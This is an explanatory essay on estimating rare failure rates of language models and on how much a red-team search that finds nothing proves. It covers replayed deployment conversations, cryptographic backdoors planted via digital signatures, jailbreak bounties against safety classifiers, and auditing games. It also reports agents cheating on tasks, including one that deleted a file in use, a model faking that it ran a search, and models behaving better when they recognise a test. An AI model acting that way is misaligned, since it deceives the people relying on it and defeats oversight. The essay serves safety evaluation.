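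Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In that test, forecasts of the worst query were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and add that real adversaries may adapt. In the misuse experiments, a red-teaming model wrote all the queries, so the forecasts are about what that attacker would find if it wrote more of them. Such forecasts are useful, and the researchers also used them to decide which of two attackers to give more computing time. They chose correctly in 79% of the cases where the choice mattered most. But to forecast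 the prevalence of bad refunds among customers, the shop would have to start from a sample of customers' requests.

It would also need the elicitation probability of each request, which can take thousands of responses to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by reweighting the model's responses to a fixed query. The method alters the target's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities can be computed, so the method avoids the problem of unknown ratios. Its estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

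Their brute-force results also show that checking a single response per query can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the rates of rarer failures by reversing the effects of a model's safety training. They compare the probabilities of each next word before and after the training, then shift them back past their original values until the failure becomes common. They then extrapolate from the altered model to the trained one. In one example, 1,024 runs of the altered model produced 124 failures, where 2,000 runs of the trained model would typically produce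 none. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement, and the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled runs. It requires full access to the model before and after the training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift sampling towards partial responses that seem likely to end in failure.

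All three methods make *p*(*x*) easier to measure, but not *u*(*x*). This matters because Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a query can change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording of a refund request may be badly wrong for another.

### Estimating a failure nobody has seen

Importance sampling needs at least one failure to reweight. Wu and Hilton wanted a method that would work even if the search found none. Their extreme example of why this should be possible is a program that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 1 in 2^256, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

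*Activation extrapolation*, a method tried on language models, uses the numbers inside the model rather than its outputs alone. The main version splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across a sample of inputs. It then treats the parts as independent and combines each first part with every second part.

As a simplified example, suppose a failure requires two internal quantities to be high at once, and each is high on 1 input in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about ten with the first quantity high and ten with the second, but probably none with both. Pairing every sampled value of the first quantity with every sampled value of the second gives 100 million combinations, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 fail. This gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in a million, even if the sample contains no failures. If the two quantities tend to be high together,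 the true rate is higher and the estimate is falsely reassuring.

Wu and Hilton tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn independently from one of eight distributions, so the probability of every input was known exactly. A "failure" meant that the model predicted one particular token next. For each distribution, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get the true rates, and chose 256 tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find many failures.

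Both importance-sampling methods beat activation extrapolation, which beat ordinary sampling. On this evidence, searching for failures is still the better way to estimate their rate, provided that the search succeeds and the ratios are known. The setting is also very different from a refund assistant's, where customers don't choose their words independently and a bad refund results from a whole conversation and a payment.

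Later work, also on small models, has made the trade-off clearer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searching for inputs often finds nothing for the rarest tokens, which gives an estimate of zero, while activation extrapolation tends to give estimates that are too high. Uncorrelated parts of the activations needn't be independent, and this affects the extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu's method moves towards the failure in steps and multiplies the chances of getting from each step to the next. It was more accurate on two of the three models and about equal on the third. But if underestimates are penalized much more heavily than overestimates, activation extrapolation can score better because it errs on the high side, which seems preferable for a safety claim.

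*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the stepwise idea to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. The researchers looked for runaway responses that waste computing power. Their program generates random prompts, keeps those that draw the longest responses, makes small changes to them and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the estimate can take as few as 200 queries. The probabilities depend on how prompts are distributed, so the researchers had to invent a distribution, using another model to turn random numbers into tokens. They warn readers to treat the results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

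### Designed scenarios and real use

Many published failure rates are averages over scenarios that someone designed. According to Eshra and colleagues, Anthropic's tool Bloom measures how often and how severely a specified behaviour occurs across generated scenarios. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

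Average cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model faces the same scenarios, so this gap is good evidence that Gemini cheats far more readily than Astra in situations like these. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the average gives every scenario the same weight. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in all 25. If the one bad scenario corresponds to 1 in 10,000 real tasks, the first model will cheat on about 0.01% of real tasks and the second on about 4%.

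The tracker also includes tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0% for cheating and 5.7% for chemical misuse. These figures don't show that cheating is more common in practice, because the first is about ordinary tasks and the second is about deliberate attacks.

A developer can better estimate how common a failure is by sampling real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for a model that has no users yet. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the failures. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new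 model's real conversations to check how accurate the forecast was.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises a study that used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so these prompts resemble an attacker's successes. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, forecasts from those prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for forecasts from the replayed conversations.

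These results are impressive, but a method that takes far less computation did about as well overall. It assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the replays beat this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours and showed no advantage on average. The replays did better in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by at least half. Those are the cases a developer most needs to know about, although nobody can tell in advance which they will be. The team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real GPT-5.4 rates, but had already made an improvement to the method since the model's release.

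The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, and changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

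Another advantage of replays over designed tests is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the designed tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Outside researchers rarely have access to recent conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old data. Even OpenAI's own sample leaves out a lot, including business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow the company to train on their data.

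The rule of three also limits what replaying real use can measure. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for it. The correction uses the same reweighting formula, but here the developer draws conversations from a log and knows the probability of picking each one. A red team could suggest which conversations to oversample.

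Suppose the refund shop has a log of two million requests and an attacker has pointed it to partly returned orders. The shop replays the 20,000 requests that look most like the attacker's successes, along with 20,000 chosen at random from the rest. The suspicious group produces 18 bad refunds and the random group none. The shop has found 18 failures by replaying 2% of its log, where a random sample of the same size would probably have contained none. But by the rule of three, the failure rate in the other 1.98 million requests could still be up to 3 in 20,000, or almost 300 more bad refunds. To lower that upper limit, the shop has to replay more requests from outside the suspicious group.

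## What it means when the search finds nothing

Suppose the shop runs an automated attacker against its refund assistant for a week, and the judge never flags a bad refund. The shop would like to conclude that the assistant is safe to use. It can't apply the rule of three, which assumes independent requests, because the attacker chose each request in light of earlier replies. The shop's argument has to go more like this:

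1. If the assistant had a serious fault, the attacker would probably have sent a request that triggers it.
2. The judge would have recognised the resulting failure.
3. The assistant behaves in the test as it does with customers.
4. The assistant that the shop tested is the one that customers will use.

If all four premises are true, finding nothing is good evidence that there is nothing serious to find. Someone who looks into a bedroom and sees no elephant can be confident that there isn't one, but should be less confident that there are no fleas. However, the result looks the same when a premise is false, so whoever runs the search has to check the premises in some other way.

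### From a null result to a probability

The first three premises are about how likely the search was to succeed. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a whole search campaign reports a failure if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports one if the system is acceptable. *q*₀ is usually above zero, because an acceptable system can have minor faults and a judge can raise false alarms.

The campaign finds nothing with probability 1 − *q*₁ if the system is unsafe and 1 − *q*₀ if it is acceptable. By Bayes' theorem,

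P(unsafe | nothing found) = P(unsafe) · (1 − *q*₁) / P(nothing found)

P(acceptable | nothing found) = P(acceptable) · (1 − *q*₀) / P(nothing found)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(nothing found) and leaves

odds after = odds before × (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)

where the odds are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Kaur uses it to extend the analysis of fixed benchmarks to any kind of red-teaming. For a shop that starts with a 50% suspicion that its assistant is unsafe, the odds before the search are 1, and a null result has these effects:

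| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

In the first row, the odds become 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. In the second, they become 5 to 9, or about 36%. In the last row, the search is just as likely to find nothing on an unsafe system as on an acceptable one, so the shop has learned nothing.

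The search in the third row would have a high attack success rate, but its null result is weak evidence. Five independent campaigns of that kind provide slightly less evidence than a single campaign from the first row. Kaur concludes that attack success rate is the wrong measure of a search's value as evidence, because it estimates only *q*₁.

The ratio also can't fall below 1 − *q*₁, because 1 − *q*₀ is at most 1. If a search misses half of all unsafe systems, finding nothing can't lower a 50% probability that a system is unsafe to less than a third, even if the search never raises a false alarm.

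The conclusion also depends on how strongly someone suspected a problem before the search. A likelihood ratio of 1/9 lowers a 90% suspicion to 50% and a 5% suspicion to about 0.6%. Two people can therefore agree on everything about a test and still disagree about whether to release the system.

How low the suspicion must fall before release depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe assistant is *L* times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice when P(unsafe) · *L* is no more than P(acceptable), so the odds that the assistant is unsafe must be at most 1/*L*. If *L* = 100 and the shop starts with a 50% suspicion, it needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower. One campaign from the first row gives 1/9, two independent campaigns give 1/81, and three give 1/729, so the shop needs three.

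Finding no failures can be strong evidence of safety if an unsafe system would fail often. If we initially think a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, 520 independent prompts without a failure reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to about 44%.

### Why a long campaign counts once

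An attacker may send the assistant 10,000 requests in a week, but these may not be independent trials. If they were, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the fault, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and the shop could be almost certain that the fault didn't exist.

But the attempts aren't independent. If the attacker decides on the first morning that sad stories are the most promising approach, it may spend the rest of the week improving them. All 10,000 requests then miss the fault in gift-card orders for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even when an expert sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks counting each attempt as a separate trial is the most likely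 misuse of the method in the evaluator's favour.

Starting again may not be enough, either. Multiplying the ratios for two campaigns is correct only if one campaign's chance of missing the fault doesn't depend on whether the other missed it. Suppose the 10% of unsafe systems that an attacker misses have faults it never looks for. A second run of the same attacker will miss them too, so two null results leave the ratio at about 1/9 instead of 1/81. The shop would do better to spend the second week on a different attacker, or on human red-teamers.

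### Measuring the search with a positive control

The shop can't estimate *q*₁ from a null result alone. It also needs a *positive control*, a system that it knows has a serious fault. If the search finds nothing in that system either, then finding nothing in the real assistant means very little.

One control is not enough to estimate a rate. If the shop plants a different fault in each of ten copies of the assistant and the search exposes nine, the obvious estimate of *q*₁ is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to almost 1. If *q*₁ were 0.56 and *q*₀ still 0.1, a null result would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 33%.

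Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that training produces by accident. Auditing games, in which one team hides a fault and another looks for it, measure detection rates only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought of planting.

Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires systems already known to be acceptable, and the search was supposed to establish whether a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on *q*₀, which errs on the side of caution by understating the strength of the null result. Kaur also says that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their search succeeds against them.

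*q*₁ can be low because the search doesn't reach the fault, the target doesn't fail during the test, or the judge doesn't detect the failure. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, *q*₁ is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a null result then lowers a 50% suspicion of a fault to 23%, rather than to the 10% it would reach if *q*₁ were 0.9.

The judge is probably the easiest of the three to check, because the shop can give it examples of known failures. A judge that reads the assistant's messages but not the payment records will miss every refund the assistant issues without mentioning it, and a longer search won't help. Making the judge stricter raises *q*₁ but usually raises *q*₀ too, so whether it strengthens a null result depends on which rises more.

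### A failure that only a key can trigger

Some faults are out of reach of any search. Suppose the refund assistant's developer made it pay any refund when the message contains a particular string of 128 random bits, and behave perfectly otherwise. An attacker that had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding the string. This makes *q*₁ and *q*₀ practically equal, so a null result is practically no evidence that the fault is absent.

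An inspector who can read the assistant's code might find the string there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to prevent this too. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone change what a model does if they know its *trigger*, an input feature that switches on otherwise absent behaviour. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications, and the firm wants to be able to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

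The construction uses *digital signatures*. A signature scheme has a private key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The firm builds the backdoor in three steps:

1. It adds a signature check to the classifier, which reads one part of every application as a message and another part as a signature.
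2. If the signature is valid, the check takes over and sets the answer. Otherwise the original classifier decides as usual.
3. To get an application approved, the firm signs it and hides the signature in details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

Checking a signature takes only the public key, so the private key is nowhere in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm without the private key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers. This is true even if the algorithm has a complete description of the backdoored classifier. Someone who has seen examples of altered applications still can't make a new one, a property the researchers call *non-replicability*. ("Efficient" has a technical meaning here, which is that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the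 size of the problem. Trying every possible signature would work in principle, but it would take far too long.)

This covers every efficient search, including methods nobody has invented yet. A better attacker may find more of the faults the original classifier already had, but it will find them in the clean version too.

The proof assumes that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers can build signatures from any such function, and the backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme. If mathematicians broke an older signature algorithm, they would disable the backdoors that use it, but the next firm could use a different one. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how to build the check as a shallow neural network using signatures based on lattice problems, the family of problems behind post-quantum cryptography. The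 general result would fail only if no secure signature scheme existed.

The result is easy to overstate, because the researchers did not try to hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's weights. Hiding the existence of a backdoor is harder than hiding its trigger. An inspector might well notice that a loan classifier contains a signature checker, which would be very suspicious, and still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

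The paper also solves the harder problem for some simple networks, which have a single hidden layer with randomly chosen weights. The firm tampers only with the random numbers used to choose those weights. Assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar construction for another type of network assumes that a different problem is hard. The drawback for the firm is that the key is a fixed change added to the input, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can use the same key on other applications.

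Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both for networks that have gone through *obfuscation*, a transformation that hides how a program works without changing what it does. The obfuscation hides the signature key inside the network. The result matters less for an auditor who can insist on seeing the network before obfuscation.

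Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They wrote a cryptographic check directly into the weights and called the resulting backdoor "unelicitable", because a defender can't trigger it without the secret, even with full access to the weights. This result again concerns searching for the trigger. They did not claim that the backdoor was undetectable, so inspecting the weights might still reveal that something is wrong.

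Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They discuss some protections that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The bank could require proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure, though the bank would also have to control the random numbers used in training. Or it could make several copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers, which cancels the effect of small changes to the application. That works only if the bank knows roughly how large the change might be, and a supplier that knows how much noise the bank adds can design the backdoor to use a larger change.

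### Would ordinary training produce such a failure?

A developer who trained its own model could reasonably reply that an adversary made each of these backdoors by choosing a key and building the model around it. Ordinary training has no such adversary, so the worst planted case may be weak evidence about the faults that ordinary training produces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives this reply some mathematical support. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through labels that mark which training inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If the attack succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule for what counts as a trigger from those labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. So the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender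 to learn.

In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender succeeded or failed together. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct its rule. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. Backdoors like those of Goldwasser and Draguns avoid this limit because their makers set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers instead of relying on labels.

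So mislabelled training data can't install a signature-like trigger, and accidental patterns in the labels presumably can't either. This is of limited help to a red team that has found nothing, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the red team has none. Kaneko points out that access to the weights doesn't provide these examples, and that the theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not finding a first trigger.

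A trigger can also be easy for a model to learn but very hard to guess. A model could readily learn to misbehave on one particular eight-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^32 such phrases, although an attacker with access to the weights could do much better than guessing at random. Other triggers are easy to think of, such as the year, which researchers used in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments.

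A model could also have a trigger that nobody planted. It might behave differently when it sees something a tester can't convincingly fake, such as a message with a real bank's valid signature or detailed news of an event that hasn't happened yet. There is no good evidence here that ordinary training produces such models, but the absence of a malicious designer doesn't rule it out.

The cryptographic results do refute the claim that a good enough search could certify any model from any supplier. But how well a search works on a model trained in good faith is an empirical question about *q*₁, which the developer has to answer with positive controls.

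### When the target recognises the test

The third premise, that the target behaves in tests as it does in use, has become harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists models' more frequent ability to distinguish tests from real deployment among the main developments since January 2025, and warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. By July 2026, the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), counted this awareness among the tendencies that now pose a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

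GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's designed tests as tests. The newer Anthropic models that held back in the simulated hacking scenarios also suspected more often that they were being tested.

A model does nothing wrong by recognising a test, just as a person can know they are taking an exam and still answer honestly. Recognition matters to the argument only if it changes the model's behaviour, which it can do in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may be more reckless than it would be with real people. When the search finds nothing, though, the concern is that the model may have behaved better because it thought someone was checking.

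Suppose a search exposes 90% of the control models, but 60% of unsafe targets would recognise the campaign as a test and behave well throughout. The search then exposes only 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of unsafe targets. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a null result lowers a 50% suspicion to about 42%, whereas the shop's controls implied it would fall to 10%. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the concern about models that hold back in tests, because the positive control becomes misleading. The control models may be bad at recognising tests, or may have a planted fault that doesn't depend on recognition.

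More attempts may not help. If the target classifies the situation as a test once and follows a single policy from then on, every later reply depends on that classification. Ten thousand good answers then provide little more information about its safety than the classification itself did.

One remedy is to make tests look more like real use, and replaying real conversations seems to work quite well. This is harder for automated red-teaming, because its purpose is to try inputs that ordinary users rarely send. These inputs uncover more of the possible faults, but they probably also make it easier for the target to tell that it is being tested.

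### Three thousand hours, and then four people

Developers have published several large null results. The best documented involve *Constitutional Classifiers*, AI models that Anthropic uses to monitor its chatbot's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological or similar weapons. The company worries most about *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get past the protections on most questions in such a field and that someone who needs weeks of advice could use repeatedly.

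Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first test in which the company offered outside participants rewards for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a universal jailbreak.

A public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons followed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), in which the company argues that its protections were good enough for a model that might help people build such weapons, gives the results. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to answer all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

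The classifiers, the questions and the participants all differed between the two tests, so it isn't clear which change led to the different results. But classifiers of this kind can have universal jailbreaks, even though the 3,000-hour test found none.

The fourth premise fails as well, as Anthropic acknowledges. Both tests used earlier versions of the classifiers. The versions Anthropic planned to release were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that there was "no guarantee" they would be as robust. To relate the earlier results to the new system, it replayed successful attacks from its bounty programme. An earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of searching blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%.

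When a replay of known attacks finds nothing, that is useful evidence that the new system is no worse against those attacks. It can't show what a determined person would find after a month with the new system, because nobody in the replay was looking for that system's particular weaknesses. The company also gives some vetted customers with legitimate needs access without the real-time classifiers, so a search against the classifiers doesn't test how those customers behave.

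Anthropic argues that a universal jailbreak takes a lot of time and skill, that the company would probably notice if one became public, and that it could fix the weakness quickly. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That estimate depends on monitoring and repair as much as on the search, and is more modest and easier to defend than a claim that no jailbreak exists.

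### How much a bounty can show

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for later versions of the classifiers, based on bounties against four systems. The previous-generation system checked inputs and outputs separately. The next read each response together with the request, and the last two added first-stage checks that use less compute. A "high-risk" finding is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak has to get answers to all eight.

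| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Combined reading | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

An estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming against the production system produced one high-risk finding, which took 30 hours. This result depends partly on the judge's standard. An answer counts only if it meets at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer does. The campaign found one serious weakness if the standard is six questions answered, but none if it is eight.

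The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. If the production system were exactly as easy to break as the last-generation one, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 198/695 × 4, or about 1.1, universal jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, the chance of finding none would still be about 32%. Someone who began 50% confident that the new system was no better would still be at least 24% confident after seeing the zero. The attempts are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than this calculation suggests.

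By the same calculation, the two-stage system's null result is much stronger evidence. At the old rate, 569,000 attempts would have produced about 3.3 universal jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none would have been about 4%. Yet Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

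The bounty's result was still good evidence that people like its participants, with their tools, time and rewards, would rarely find a universal jailbreak. The outside experts conducted a different search, with a higher *q*₁. A finding that nobody broke a system is evidence about what the people or programs that tried could do.

The size of the reward also affects what it means when a search finds nothing. Anthropic's bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which the company calculated as $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. A criminal group or a government might value one far more. Anthropic recognised that a higher price elsewhere could undermine the programme, and planned to watch for black markets in jailbreaks.

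What an empty search means also depends on the testers' access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked a request, but a tester who sees the score can tell when an attempt is getting closer. It is therefore more reassuring when these testers find nothing than when outsiders do. If they do find something, an outsider may take much longer to find it.

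### Anvil

In October 2026, Anthropic met its goal of matching its bug bounties with an automated system, Anvil. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as using Claude, the company's own model, to search for jailbreaks autonomously and design better safeguards. Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11.

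Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports a comparison across 24 combinations of eight challenges and three generations of classifiers. Anvil beat the best human finding in 23 of them and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a bounty against a biological classifier in which people worked for more than seven weeks and 430 hours. They found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. In a separate test, Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

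These results show that, in nearly every combination, people in the earlier bounties had missed a weakness more severe than the best one they found. Before Anvil, a question for which 430 hours of work had produced no severe jailbreak looked fairly safe. A stronger searcher can turn an old null result into a positive control by showing what the weaker searcher missed. On this evidence, the bounties' *q*₁ for the most severe jailbreaks was low.

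The same could happen to Anvil. It beat people in 23 of 24 comparisons, which shows that it searches better than the bounty participants but not what share of the remaining weaknesses it finds. Because it runs on Claude, it may also share some blind spots with the people and models that built Claude's defences. Anthropic had set the goal partly in the hope of staying ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams, but the comparison doesn't test that because the people in it were bounty participants.

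Still, a null result from Anvil would be considerably stronger evidence than one from a bounty. And because a run takes a day or two, the company can repeat the search on the version it is about to release instead of relying on results from an older one.

### When the suspected fault is the model's own aims

Jailbreak searches at least have a clear target, a detailed answer to a forbidden question. Searching for *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of aims that its developer didn't intend, is harder because a misaligned model might behave well on almost every input and might recognise the tests.

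Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from this source is low. A central claim is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on four things: the null result of its alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how it trained these particular models. It lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than it believes.

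METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

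Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate the catastrophic harm if a model had general misalignment that its assessment had missed. Its argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, and so partly on how good the search was.

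## Auditing games: testing the searcher on planted faults

*Auditing games* provide positive controls. One team plants a hidden fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The share of planted faults that the auditors find estimates *q*₁, which the likelihood ratio for a null result depends on. Researchers often call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, by analogy with the animals biologists study in laboratories.

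The rules of an auditing game greatly affect how hard it is. Suppose the refund shop pays a contractor to plant faults in copies of its assistant. The auditors' job is much easier if they know that a copy pays out wrongly on some kind of order, and only have to work out which kind, than if they know only that something may be wrong. The job is harder still if some copies are clean, because then the auditors can't win by calling every copy faulty.

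What auditors can find also depends on their access. Auditors who can only chat with the assistant have the same access as a customer. With its weights, they can examine its activations or retrain it, and with its training data, they may find the documents used to plant the fault. The rules also have to define success, which might mean describing the fault, including it in a list of ten guesses, or just separating the faulty copies from the clean ones.

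The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a game of this kind in 2021. According to *What progress have we made on automated auditing?* (Chan, 2024), an attacker starts from a specification of how a model should behave and produces a model that violates it, and an auditor has to find the violation. Hubinger wanted researchers to build AI systems that could play the auditor. He thought failing would also be useful, because it would show them a specific kind of attack that they could not build an auditor to catch.

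### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human raters and may have biases that no human rater shares. The planted objective was to exploit those biases.

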